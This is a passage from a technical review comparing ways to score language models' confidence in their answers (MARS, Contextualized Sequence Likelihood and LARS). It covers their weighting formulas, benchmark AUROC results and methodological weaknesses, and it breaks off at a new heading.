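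Long names add a further complication, because the published pseudocode divides a phrase's importance among its tokens before the softmax. In a six-token name with an importance of 0.95, each token gets 0.158. A one-token phrase with an importance of only 0.21 would score about 0.05 higher than each of those tokens, and would get 96% of the weight the softmax divides between the two phrases. Dividing the importance after the softmax would avoid this.

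Bakman and colleagues don't report how the results change with either constant, the temperature of 0.01 or the equal mixture.

### What removing phrases repairs

MARS removes "Shake" and "-speare" together because they belong to one phrase, so BEM is never given half a name. The same grouping helps with the Austrian composer. When a model is uncertain between "an Austrian" and "a German", the uncertainty falls on the article, which TokenSAR would give little weight. Flair should put "an" and "Austrian" in one noun phrase, so the article gets the same weight as the nationality. This wasn't the stated purpose of using phrases, but it handles one of the harder cases for any method that weights tokens by meaning.

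Repetition remains a problem. In "She won it in 1903, so the year is 1903", removing either year leaves the other, so BEM should accept both shortened versions. The sharp softmax can reduce this problem or make it worse. If each "1903" has a share of 0.04 and every other token 0.01, each year still gets 20 times the weight of any other token. But if an error in BEM's output raises the share of "so" to 0.09, "so" gets 148 times the weight of either year.

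### When the whole answer is one phrase

If a model answers only "William Shakespeare", there is one phrase to mask. Its tokens have equal shares, so the softmax gives each a weight of $1/L$, and MARS equals the length-normalised score. The reference answers in the datasets that Bakman and colleagues used are mostly of this kind, such as "Sinclair Lewis" or "Bahamas". If a model replied in the same style, MARS would rarely differ from the length-normalised score.

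Their prompt prevents this. It starts with two worked examples, one of which answers a question about Australia with "The capital city of Australia is Canberra", and the models imitate the full sentence. Most of an answer in this style repeats the question. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.50 and each of the six words before it 0.98, with one token per word. The length-normalised score is 0.89 for the full sentence but 0.50 for "Canberra" alone, if the name's probability is still 0.50. With all the importance on the name, MARS gives 0.67 and 0.50. The gap is smaller, but it remains because the other words keep half their uniform weight.

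This dilution matters when some answers have more filler than others. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which would hardly change if every answer had the same amount of filler. The reported gains therefore apply to full-sentence answers. Asking for short answers might remove some of the same problem without extra computation, but Bakman and colleagues did not test that. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses MARS as one measure of the internal confidence of OLMo 2, an open model, although its standard factual prompts ask for a single letter, which leaves no filler to discount.

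### A model that imitates the procedure in one pass

Computing MARS weights as defined requires running Flair once and then BEM once for every phrase. To avoid this, Bakman and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter model to predict the result. They started from a standard BERT model and replaced its last layer with two small ones. The first marks each token as the start or the inside of a phrase, and the second gives the token's importance. The model reads the question and answer together and needs only one pass, regardless of the answer's length.

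Bakman and colleagues built the training data from 69,192 questions in the TriviaQA training set and all 87,925 in the Natural Questions training set. Four language models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, its chat version, Mistral and Falcon) generated the answers. Flair supplied the phrase labels and the BEM procedure the importance labels, so none of the labels came from people. They suggest that human labels might improve the weights. Producing the labels took about 200 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors, and training took 7 hours.

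The losses on training and validation data are nearly equal (0.196 and 0.190 for importance), so the model did not just memorise its examples. The losses don't show how closely its weights match the full procedure's, or whether the full procedure would detect errors better. In the published samples, the model gives "Tokyo" a weight of 0.994 in "Tokyo is the capital city of Japan" and "Mars" a weight of 0.956 in "It is Mars".

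At inference, MARS needs much less computation than TokenSAR. TokenSAR runs a model of about 355 million parameters once for each token, while MARS runs a 110-million-parameter model once for the whole answer. Bakman and colleagues put the difference at a factor of 30 for a ten-token answer and reason that it grows with answer length. They also report that MARS adds about 1.5% to the computation and memory of a 7-billion-parameter model. Both figures match simple ratios of parameter counts. They are not timings, and TokenSAR's passes can run in parallel.

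### The Burj Khalifa example

Bakman and colleagues applied both methods to one long answer to show how the weights differ. The question was which building is the tallest in the world. The answer opens with "The Burj Khalifa in Dubai", mentions its height, repeats the question's wording and ends with praise for the tower's "modern engineering and architecture".

| Part of the answer | Equal weights | TokenSAR | MARS before mixing | MARS after mixing |
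|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Burj Khalifa | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| modern engineering and architecture | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Everything else | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

The published values are the per-token values for TokenSAR and the values for MARS before mixing with $1/L$. The other columns can be calculated from these if both methods use the same 38 tokens, six of which belong to the name.

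TokenSAR gives the name slightly less weight than equal weighting would, and it gives the largest weights to the decorative closing phrase. Of its 38 weights, 30 lie between 0.022 and 0.024, as expected for TokenSAR in long answers, where the weights flatten. The MARS importance model gives the name a weight of 0.84. After the mixture, the name has about half of the total weight, which is less extreme than the published figure but still more than three times its share under TokenSAR.

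The softmax keeps the MARS weights from flattening. If one phrase scores clearly higher than the others, it gets close to half of the total weight, no matter how many filler tokens surround it.

Bakman and colleagues chose this example, a single answer in which the right phrase is obvious to any reader. It shows what the two sets of weights look like, but not which set detects more errors. The natural test would be to compare TokenSAR and MARS on the same answers, but they do not report one. Their argument against TokenSAR rests on this example, the compute estimate and the advantage of phrases over tokens within MARS.

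### The reported gains

The main experiment covers the four models that generated the training answers, plus Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They answered 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, 3,610 from Natural Questions and 6,642 from WebQA, without a supporting passage. GPT-3.5 compared each answer with the reference and labelled it correct or false. Bakman and colleagues computed Confidence, predictive entropy and semantic entropy with the length-normalised score and then with MARS, using five sampled answers for both kinds of entropy. The table gives the gain from MARS in AUROC points (one point is 0.01), averaged across the five models.

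| Question set | Confidence | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4.9 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Natural Questions | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| WebQA | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

MARS improves the result in all 45 comparisons, but these share questions and models, so they are far from independent. Each figure also comes from a single run because of the computation required. Still, a gain of nearly five points on 8,000 questions is much larger than chance in the choice of questions would normally produce. Gains of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance. In a later test on a much smaller model, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports MARS slightly behind perplexity, at 0.626 against 0.628, which is well within the margin of error.

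Semantic entropy gains least from MARS, at most 1.5 points for any model on the three sets, as expected for a method that already groups answers by meaning. Even without MARS, it scores higher than Confidence and predictive entropy with MARS in all 15 settings, although Bakman and colleagues say that MARS makes those two methods competitive with it. On TriviaQA, basic semantic entropy averages 0.791, against 0.748 for Confidence with MARS, but it requires far more computation. For a system that can generate only one answer per question, the improvement in Confidence is the useful result.

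The importance model was trained on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, though not the ones in the test, and the gains are smallest on WebQA, the only dataset it was not trained on. Training on questions from the same datasets may explain part of this difference, but probably not all of it, since Natural Questions supplied more of the training questions than TriviaQA and shows half the gain. The importance model seems to carry over to a new language model. None of the training answers came from Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, yet its Confidence gains of 5.8, 2.3 and 1.6 points are close to or above the averages. However, some of the training answers came from a smaller version of the same model.

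All three baselines use length-normalised scores. The comparison leaves out plain sequence probability, which sometimes outperforms them, so the results don't show whether MARS would beat it.

On medical questions, MARS improves Confidence and predictive entropy by less than its average gains on the three main sets, but improves semantic entropy by more. Working with physicians, Bakman and colleagues selected 415 MedMCQA questions that have an objective answer even without the multiple-choice options. A medical version of Llama 2 answered them, and GPT-4 judged the answers. MARS raised Confidence by 0.5 points, from 0.624 to 0.629, predictive entropy by 0.8 and semantic entropy by 1.6. With so few questions, sampling error alone could explain differences of this size. Bakman and colleagues suggest that the low scores overall may come from medical answers needing explanations of several sentences,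 which is also the kind of text furthest from BEM's training data.

### Phrases, tokens and the most uncertain piece

Two further experiments on TriviaQA show which parts of the design matter. In the first, Bakman and colleagues masked single tokens instead of phrases.

| AUROC of Confidence | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised score | 0.702 | 0.726 |
| MARS, masking tokens | 0.725 | 0.753 |
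| MARS, masking phrases | 0.751 | 0.780 |

Masking single tokens achieves about half of the gain, and masking whole phrases adds the rest. With predictive entropy, masking single tokens achieves more than three quarters of the gain. A token-by-token version with BEM still improves on equal weights here, so the advantage does not come only from keeping names whole.

In the second experiment, Bakman and colleagues gave all of a phrase's importance to either its least certain token or its most certain one, instead of dividing it equally among the tokens. Giving it to the least certain token works about as well as equal sharing for Confidence (0.751 and 0.777) and slightly better for predictive entropy. Giving it to the most certain token lowers Confidence to 0.699 and 0.722, just below the length-normalised score. Identifying the right phrase therefore doesn't help if the weight goes to a nearly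 certain token like "-speare".

With equal sharing, the score also still depends on how words are split into tokens. When the two-token "Shakespeare" is the whole answer, MARS gives the same 0.63 as length normalisation. Putting all the importance on "Shake" would lower the score to 0.50, but not to the 0.40 of a one-token name, because MARS mixes the importance with $1/L$.

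## Contextualized Sequence Likelihood: weights from the model's own attention

TokenSAR and MARS both need a second model to determine which tokens matter. Contextualized Sequence Likelihood (CSL), which Lin and colleagues presented in November 2024, takes its token weights from the attention values of the language model that generated the answer. A language model computes these values whenever it processes text.

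A language model represents each token by a list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns nonnegative weights that add up to 1 to that token and all the tokens before it, then adds information from them in proportion to these weights. The weights vary widely between heads; for example, one head may give most of its weight to the preceding token and another to a name several sentences back. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads and LLaMA2-13B has 1,600.

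### Asking for a verdict and ignoring it

Once the model has answered, CSL puts the question and the answer into a new prompt that asks whether the answer is correct, Y or N. The prompt begins with four worked examples, including one in which an answer with a grammar mistake is labelled correct, and ends with "Decision:". From this prompt, CSL uses only the attention from the last token to each token of the answer, not the verdict. The model has to predict Y or N at that last token, so its attention there should favour the tokens that decide whether the answer is right.

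If $a_l$ is the attention to the $l$-th token of the answer, the weights and the score are

$$w_l=\frac{a_l}{\sum_{m=1}^{L}a_m},\qquad \text{CSL}(s,x)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}w_l\log P(s_l\mid s_{<l},x)$$

The token probabilities still come from the original answer, so the new prompt affects only the weights. Suppose the last token gives 0.06 of its attention to "density", 0.01 each to "of" and "an", 0.02 to "object", and the other 0.90 to the rest of the prompt. The relevance weights are then 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. With these weights and the earlier token probabilities, the weighted geometric mean is 0.70 for "density of an object" and 0.47 for "pressure of an object".

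Lin and colleagues also tested CSL-Next, a variant without the second prompt. It takes the attention from the point where the model has finished its answer and is about to predict the next token. They reasoned that some attention heads might give more weight to the critical words even without a prompt to do so.

Neither version deletes anything, so neither produces the broken words that Lin and colleagues object to in TokenSAR. Repetition is also less of a problem, because both mentions of "1903" in an answer can receive attention. But split words can still cause a problem for attention. Once the model has read "-speare", the list of numbers for that token can represent the whole name, so a head that picks out the author may well give its weight to "-speare" and little to "Shake". The weight would then fall on the nearly certain token, which was enough to cancel the gain from MARS.

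### Choosing ten heads

Many heads probably deal with grammar or other matters unrelated to the question, so Lin and colleagues choose heads by experiment. They take 1,000 questions for which they know whether the model's answer is correct. For each head, they score every answer using that head's weights alone and measure the AUROC. They then average the attention of the ten heads with the highest AUROC and test the result on the remaining questions.

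With so many heads to choose from, a few could score well by chance. Lin and colleagues checked this for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions by ranking all 1,024 heads on the validation questions and again on the test questions. The rank correlation was above 97%, and the best heads on the validation questions also did well on the test questions. Part of this stability comes from the set-up, because every head is scored on the same answers and token probabilities, and an easy batch of questions raises all the scores. The check also compares questions only within one dataset. Still, lucky choices of heads can't inflate the main results, because the test questions aren't used to choose them.

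Performance peaks at around ten heads but varies little near that number, and even a single head beats equal weights. Averaging every head avoids selection, so it needs no labelled answers. With this average, CSL still beats the length-normalised score, but CSL-Next does significantly worse than that score, so the improvement depends on the prompt when heads are not selected.

The selection step is easy to omit when reimplementing the method. LM-Polygraph is an open-source library of uncertainty scores, and its *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.csl* averages the attention of all heads. Anyone who benchmarks CSL with this code is testing a weaker method than the published one.

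### One answer, three questions

Lin and colleagues tested whether the model's attention to parts of an answer depends on the question. They paired one answer, about Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landing on the Moon on July 20, 1969, with a "when", a "who" and a "what" question. For each head of Mistral-7B, they measured how much more attention the date received under the "when" question than under the other two on average. They did the same for the people under "who" and the event under "what". Attention to the relevant part rose in all three cases, with p-values of at most $9\times10^{-90}$.

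Those p-values treat the 1,024 heads as independent observations, but the heads all belong to one model reading one sentence. The experiment shows that the shift is widespread among the heads, but it can't show how often the shift occurs across answers. It also shows that the same date gets more weight when the user asks for a date, which couldn't happen if the weights depended on the answer alone.

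The agreement between CSL and CSL-Next is weaker evidence. Although the two prompts are quite different, the two methods' weights for the same answer are nearly always positively correlated, usually with a correlation close to 1. Lin and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the weights are meaningful. However, both sets of heads were selected by the same criterion, on the same token probabilities, so they would tend to agree whatever property of the weights that criterion selects for. Lin and colleagues concede that in some answers the selected heads give more weight to tokens that a person would not consider important.

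### Results on three question sets

The main comparison covers LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on TriviaQA, CoQA and Natural Questions. Two of the scores compared with CSL have not been described yet. P(true) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct, so it relies on the kind of verdict that CSL does not use. The similarity-graph score measures how well the original answer agrees with five more sampled answers. The table gives AUROC in points, with standard deviations over ten random splits of the questions into validation and test sets.

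| Dataset and model | Sequence probability | Length-normalised | TokenSAR | P(true) | Similarity graph | CSL | CSL-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaMA2 | 88.2 ± 0.1 | 87.9 ± 0.1 | 87.9 ± 0.1 | 64.8 ± 0.2 | 81.7 ± 0.3 | 89.7 ± 0.2 | 89.6 ± 0.2 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 88.8 ± 0.2 | 88.6 ± 0.1 | 88.7 ± 0.1 | 68.8 ± 0.3 | 81.9 ± 0.3 | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 90.7 ± 0.2 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma | 88.7 ± 0.1 | 88.1 ± 0.1 | 88.1 ± 0.1 | 81.8 ± 0.2 | 84.0 ± 0.2 | 89.7 ± 0.1 | 89.4 ± 0.1 |
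| CoQA, LLaMA2 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 72.6 ± 0.4 | 72.8 ± 0.5 | 53.6 ± 0.4 | 69.9 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.7 | 73.4 ± 0.6 |
| CoQA, Mistral | 69.0 ± 0.4 | 70.6 ± 0.4 | 70.9 ± 0.4 | 52.3 ± 0.4 | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 71.8 ± 0.8 | 71.9 ± 0.6 |
| CoQA, Gemma | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 72.0 ± 0.6 | 72.4 ± 0.6 | 56.0 ± 0.4 | 70.0 ± 0.7 | 73.3 ± 0.6 | 73.6 ± 0.6 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA2 | 66.6 ± 0.3 | 69.5 ± 0.5 | 70.4 ± 0.5 | 52.5 ± 0.5 | 71.6 ± 0.5 | 73.7 ± 0.5 | 73.5 ± 0.5 |
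| Natural Questions, Mistral | 69.2 ± 0.5 | 71.1 ± 0.5 | 72.6 ± 0.5 | 54.8 ± 0.5 | 73.0 ± 0.5 | 76.7 ± 0.4 | 75.7 ± 0.7 |
| Natural Questions, Gemma | 72.1 ± 0.7 | 75.8 ± 0.7 | 75.9 ± 0.7 | 63.7 ± 0.5 | 73.3 ± 0.7 | 78.0 ± 0.6 | 77.2 ± 0.7 |

CSL beats all five methods it is compared with in all nine settings, but the comparison does not include MARS. Its average lead over the length-normalised score is 4.0 points on Natural Questions, 1.9 on TriviaQA and 1.1 on CoQA. TokenSAR's average lead over the same baseline is 0.9 points on Natural Questions and close to zero on TriviaQA.

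CSL offers a moderate gain for users who discard doubtful answers. Mistral-7B answers 52.9% of the Natural Questions test set correctly. As the user progressively discards the least certain answers, the accuracy of the rest averages 69.3% with the length-normalised score, 70.6% with TokenSAR and 72.3% with CSL, compared with 86.6% for a perfect ordering. The corresponding PRR values are 0.49, 0.53 and 0.57.

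The small standard deviations understate the uncertainty. Any two of the ten TriviaQA test sets share about 90% of their questions, so the deviations mostly reflect how the questions were split, and less how results would vary with new questions. This matters somewhat on CoQA, where CSL leads TokenSAR by only 0.6 to 0.9 points.

The choice of correctness judge makes little difference to CSL's measured lead. Lin and colleagues combined the ratings of GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B. On a sample of 720 answers, the combined labels matched human labels 91.8% of the time for Natural Questions and 98.2% for the other two datasets. When they used LLaMA2-70B alone, CSL's average lead over the length-normalised score changed by at most about 0.1 points on any dataset.

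P(true) performs close to chance on CoQA for all the models, and on Natural Questions for LLaMA2 and Mistral. The same models provide useful attention weights when asked a similar question, which suggests that a model can locate the important part of an answer even when it can't judge whether the answer is correct. However, the two prompts differ, and Lin and colleagues don't report how well the Y or N responses to their own prompt would have performed.

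The table understates how well the similarity-graph score can perform, because its extra answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes them less varied. At a temperature of 1.0, with five extra answers, it beats CSL on CoQA by 2.3 to 3.3 points. The two are within 0.6 points of each other on Natural Questions, and CSL stays ahead on TriviaQA. The similarity-graph score needs those five extra answers and many pairwise comparisons per question, while CSL needs one more pass through the model.

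### CSL inside semantic entropy

Lin and colleagues also replace the length-normalised score in semantic entropy with CSL. This raises AUROC by an average of 2.2 points on Natural Questions, 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.4 on CoQA. Each gain is between a third and a little over half of what CSL adds when it scores a single answer, the same pattern as with MARS. At the higher sampling temperature, the gains shrink further, and Gemma does slightly worse on CoQA with CSL (77.1 against 77.2).

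With a single answer, CSL performs much closer to semantic entropy than MARS did. Ordinary length-normalised semantic entropy still beats CSL in six of the nine settings, mainly on CoQA. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the two are never more than one point apart. CSL needs only one answer instead of several, which is perhaps the strongest practical argument for it.

### What the labelled questions contribute

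The comparison with TokenSAR is uneven because CSL uses 1,000 labelled answers for each model and dataset, while TokenSAR uses none. The results may also understate TokenSAR's performance if Lin and colleagues left the question out of TokenSAR's comparisons, as their description of the method implies.

A user with 1,000 labelled answers could pick the better of the two plain scores for each dataset, but CSL would still do better, since it beats both on every dataset. The user could also try something more ambitious, such as training a scoring function, and CSL's results don't show whether choosing heads is the best way to use the labels.

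Lin and colleagues also do not show that the chosen heads judge relevance. Their selection method favours any weights that separate right answers from wrong ones, and token position could explain part of that separation. A head that always favoured the start of an answer would give more weight to "Shake" than to "-speare", regardless of meaning. This is plausible because the answers are often short. The prompt for Natural Questions starts with five examples, whose answers include "Lorne Balfe" and "November 9, 2018". Such answers contain little filler to discount, yet CSL has its largest gains on this dataset, presumably from unequal weights within a single name or phrase. Fixed weights by position, tuned on the same 1,000 questions, would be a useful control, but Lin and colleagues do not report one.

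Contextualized Sequence Likelihood tests transfer by using attention heads chosen on CoQA to score answers from the other two datasets, where the models have no passage to read.

| Dataset and model | Length-normalised | CSL, heads from the same dataset | CSL, heads from CoQA | CSL-Next, heads from CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaMA2 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 88.6 ± 0.9 | 88.4 ± 0.9 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 88.6 | 90.8 | 89.7 ± 1.4 | 88.5 ± 1.9 |
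| TriviaQA, Gemma | 88.1 | 89.7 | 89.0 ± 0.6 | 87.4 ± 0.9 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA2 | 69.5 | 73.7 | 70.9 ± 1.7 | 70.1 ± 2.1 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral | 71.1 | 76.7 | 72.7 ± 3.3 | 72.3 ± 2.7 |
| Natural Questions, Gemma | 75.8 | 78.0 | 77.2 ± 1.1 | 75.0 ± 1.3 |

On average, CSL keeps about half of its gain on TriviaQA and less than 40% on Natural Questions. The transferred heads still beat equal weights in all six settings, so their usefulness must not be specific to CoQA. But the standard deviations are several times larger than before, and with Mistral on Natural Questions, some CoQA samples probably yield heads that do worse than equal weights. CSL's lead over TokenSAR on that dataset shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.6. CSL-Next falls below the length-normalised score in three of the six settings, which supports Lin and colleagues' recommendation of the prompted version.

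CSL also requires access to the model's attention weights, so in practice users have to run the model themselves, whereas TokenSAR works with any service that returns token probabilities. Reading the attention weights can take a lot of memory. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.attention_eliciting_prompt* copies the attention between every pair of tokens in the prompt, which is about a billion numbers for 1,000 tokens and the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. CSL needs only the last row of each head's attention table, so a more careful implementation could avoid most of this memory use.

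### Attention in later scores

Among more recent work, the score in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) is closest to CSL. It starts from the least probable tokens in the generated code. A low probability may only mean that the same code could have been written correctly in several ways, or that the syntax is rare. The method therefore scales each token's uncertainty by the attention that later tokens give it, and keeps only the highest values. Because it uses attention within the generated code, it doesn't need to ask the model whether the code is correct. But early tokens have more tokens after them than late ones do, and the last token has none, so the weights can again reflect position rather than importance.

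Position also affects attention when it is traced through a model's reasoning. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) reduces the weights of the most recent tokens because models tend to attend strongly to them regardless of content. CSL makes no such correction, although choosing heads by AUROC may exclude those most affected by position.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, use attention for a different purpose. They noticed that certain heads usually give a high weight to the preceding token, but much less when the model writes something false. In one example, Llama-3.1 8B says that Henry VIII is holding a falcon in a portrait where he holds gloves and a dagger, and the attention of one head drops sharply at "falcon". Their method, RAUQ, turns this into a confidence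 $c_l$ for each token:

$$c_l=\alpha P(s_l\mid s_{<l},x)+(1-\alpha)\,a_{l,l-1}\,c_{l-1}$$

Here $a_{l,l-1}$ is the attention from token $l$ to the one before it, and $\alpha$ is 0.2 for models without instruction tuning. The first token's confidence is its probability. RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of the token confidences and takes the highest result among the middle layers. More attention always raises confidence in RAUQ, so attention serves as evidence about truth rather than relevance. CSL instead uses attention to give a token more weight, whether its probability is high or low.

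RAUQ also picks its heads without labels, taking the head in each layer with the highest average attention to the preceding token. For Llama-3.1 8B, the head chosen most often is the same for CoQA and a translation dataset in 11 of the 13 layers used. Choosing heads with labelled examples instead leaves the average PRR practically unchanged, at 0.394 against 0.395. This stability doesn't extend to CSL, because attention to the preceding token is much easier to identify than attention to the token that answers the question.

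On question answering, RAUQ has an average AUROC of 0.727 across four models, compared with 0.720 for the sequence probability, 0.714 for perplexity and 0.710 for SAR. Vazhentsev and colleagues did not compare RAUQ with CSL. They tried multiplying each token's probability by its attention, which lowered the average PRR for Llama-3.1 8B from 0.413 to 0.322. This isn't evidence against CSL, because multiplying adds the logarithm of the attention to the score, while CSL uses attention as an exponent.

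## LARS: a scoring function trained on labelled answers

Learnable Response Scoring (LARS) uses labelled answers to train its whole scoring function, whereas CSL uses them to choose attention heads, which then supply ordinary token weights. Yaldiz and colleagues released LARS in 2024 and revised it in 2025. Its scoring function is a small neural network that computes a single score from the question, the answer and the token probabilities.

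### Errors that no weights can correct

The hedged Burj Khalifa answer is one reason to give up fixed weights, because no weighting of the probabilities can reflect the doubt in "might". MARS groups the words of a phrase, but it can't use a word in one phrase to adjust how much to trust a name in another.

Yaldiz and colleagues also found that the probabilities themselves are biased. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer TriviaQA questions and sorted the questions by the type of answer required. The model was about equally accurate on dates and on people's names, but it gave date tokens higher probabilities. A wrong date can therefore easily score higher than a right name. Relevance weights don't correct this, because any weighting method gives a date all the weight when it is the whole answer. A correction would have to treat a probability of 0.8 as weaker evidence of a correct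 answer for a date than for a name.

Some of this bias may come from how the model splits numbers. Llama 2 writes them digit by digit, so a year such as 1960 begins with "1" and "9", which are easy to guess for most events in a trivia quiz. These digits raise the average, as "-speare" does in "Shakespeare".

The last objection is about language. The helper models that TokenSAR and MARS rely on may not exist for some languages.

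### How LARS takes in a probability

Yaldiz and colleagues built LARS from RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model with 125 million parameters, by adding a layer that outputs one number. The input is the question and then the answer, with each answer token followed by its probability. RoBERTa represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, so each probability must also be a vector of that size.

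To make one, LARS divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $k$ ranges, chosen so that each contains about the same number of tokens from the training data. If a probability falls in the $r$-th range, its vector $v$ has ones in the $r$-th block and zeros elsewhere:

$$v_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } (r-1)\frac dk< j\le r\frac dk\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is 768, and a fixed divisor then scales the vector to the usual size of a word vector. Eight ranges generally worked best, which makes each block 96 numbers long. With invented boundaries at 0.35, 0.62, 0.82, 0.93, 0.98, 0.995 and 0.999, "density of an object" becomes:

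| | density | of | an | object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Range | 4th | 1st | 2nd | 5th |
| Positions set to one | 289–384 | 1–96 | 97–192 | 385–480 |

All probabilities in a range get the same vector, so with these boundaries LARS can't distinguish a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.30. In a plain product of probabilities, the first would lower the score 300 times as much as the second, so the coarse ranges prevent one very improbable token from dominating the result. Yaldiz and colleagues warn that too few ranges hide real differences between probabilities, while too many make the network more likely to learn accidental ones.

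For training, each answer has a label $g$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The network's output $o$ passes through the logistic function $\sigma$, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and training minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\big[g\log\sigma(o)+(1-g)\log(1-\sigma(o))\big]$$

This loss is lowest on average when $\sigma(o)$ equals the chance that the answer is right. Minimizing it therefore tends to calibrate LARS on data like its training data, whereas a weighted product of token probabilities has no built-in tendency to be calibrated.

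The network can learn that "might" lowers the value of the name after it, or that dates need higher probabilities than names. But it has no exponents $w_l$ to show how much each token counted, and Yaldiz and colleagues list this loss of interpretability as a limitation. Another limitation is input length, since RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens and each answer token takes up two places. Adding the probability vector to the token's own vector would avoid the doubling. They found that this works less well on average, though still better than hand-made scores.

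### Results on trivia and search questions

Yaldiz and colleagues took about 13,000 training questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and had each language model answer every question six times. Removing duplicates left about 60,000 question-answer pairs. They used GPT-3.5 to compare the answers with the reference answers and label them right or wrong. They usually trained a separate LARS network for each model and dataset, which takes about four hours on one graphics processor. The table shows AUROC on new questions from the same datasets.

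| Dataset and model | Confidence, length-normalised | Confidence, LARS | Semantic entropy, length-normalised | Semantic entropy, LARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B | 0.697 | 0.851 | 0.795 | 0.849 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.748 | 0.872 | 0.835 | 0.866 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 0.722 | 0.844 | 0.810 | 0.854 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 7B | 0.628 | 0.819 | 0.749 | 0.821 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 13B | 0.655 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.866 |
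| Natural Questions, Llama 2 7B | 0.677 | 0.780 | 0.721 | 0.772 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B | 0.697 | 0.812 | 0.759 | 0.794 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral 7B | 0.666 | 0.782 | 0.727 | 0.778 |
| Natural Questions, Gemma 7B | 0.610 | 0.794 | 0.700 | 0.785 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 2 13B | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.733 | 0.779 |

LARS raises the AUROC of Confidence by an average of 0.156 on TriviaQA and 0.128 on Natural Questions, and beats MARS and TokenSAR in every setting. Each figure comes from a single run, but gains this large on thousands of questions are not due to chance.

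Confidence with LARS beats ordinary semantic entropy in all ten settings, though it uses one answer instead of five. Semantic entropy with LARS is better than Confidence with LARS in four settings and worse in six, and the average difference is close to zero. So sampling more answers helps little once the scorer is trained on the right kind of question.

LARS is trained on labels from the dataset it is tested on, which gives it an advantage over the hand-made scores, since they use no labels. SAPLMA, a classifier that predicts correctness from the language model's internal activations, is a fairer comparison because Yaldiz and colleagues trained it on the same amount of labelled data. It averages 0.735 on TriviaQA, against 0.846 for Confidence with LARS, so labels alone do not guarantee a good score.

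*Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a predictor on both hidden activations and features such as the entropy at each token. If the model that wrote the answer is closed, an open model processes the question and answer and supplies these features instead. LARS uses no hidden activations, but it needs the token probabilities from the model that wrote the answer. Yaldiz and colleagues do not compare the two approaches.

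GPT-3.5 labelled both the training and test answers, so LARS could also gain from learning GPT-3.5's labelling biases. A human check found that 96% of the labels were correct, so any such gain should be small.

### What the text contributes without the probabilities

To find out where the improvement comes from, Yaldiz and colleagues trained versions of the scorer with parts of the input missing. These results are for Confidence with Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA.

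| Scorer | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised score | 0.697 | 0.481 |
| MARS | 0.751 | 0.576 |
| Trained on question and answer, no probabilities | 0.750 | 0.581 |
| Trained on probabilities, no text | 0.721 | 0.372 |
| Trained on answer and probabilities, no question | 0.832 | 0.720 |
| LARS | 0.851 | 0.760 |

The scorer without probabilities receives no information about how certain Llama 2 was, yet it detects errors as well as MARS does. It may have learned that Llama 2 usually gets some kinds of question wrong, or that evasive answers are rarely right. RoBERTa's pretraining may also help it detect some false answers. In any case, part of LARS's gain comes from predicting which questions and answers tend to be wrong, not from weighting the tokens better.

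Adding the probabilities to the text raises AUROC by 0.101, so they still matter. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that LARS needs to integrate the two kinds of information, but the gain doesn't require LARS to connect individual words with their probabilities. If the text-only score and MARS were independent among right answers and among wrong ones, and both followed normal distributions of equal spread, adding the two scores, suitably scaled, would give an AUROC of about 0.83. Real scores overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower, but adding the scores is the obvious control, and the paper doesn't include it.

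A simpler network received a single vector for the meaning of the whole text, followed by the list of probabilities. It reached only 0.666, less than the 0.721 from probabilities alone. The network probably learned badly from its larger input, so its score doesn't show how much can be achieved without matching words to probabilities.

Combining the probabilities in a better way doesn't explain much either. The scorer that uses only probabilities has a higher AUROC than the length-normalised score but a clearly lower PRR.

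Leaving out the question lowers performance by only 0.019, which is surprising for a method meant to judge relevance to the question. The prompts asked for one-sentence answers, which often restate the question, so the scorer may still get most of the question's content. Even without the question, LARS performs far better than MARS, which uses it.

Yaldiz and colleagues also don't directly test their objections about hedges and biased probabilities. LARS can in principle correct both problems, but its high scores don't show that it does, because the paper reports only overall AUROC and PRR, without separate results for hedged answers or for dates and names.

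### How many labels it needs

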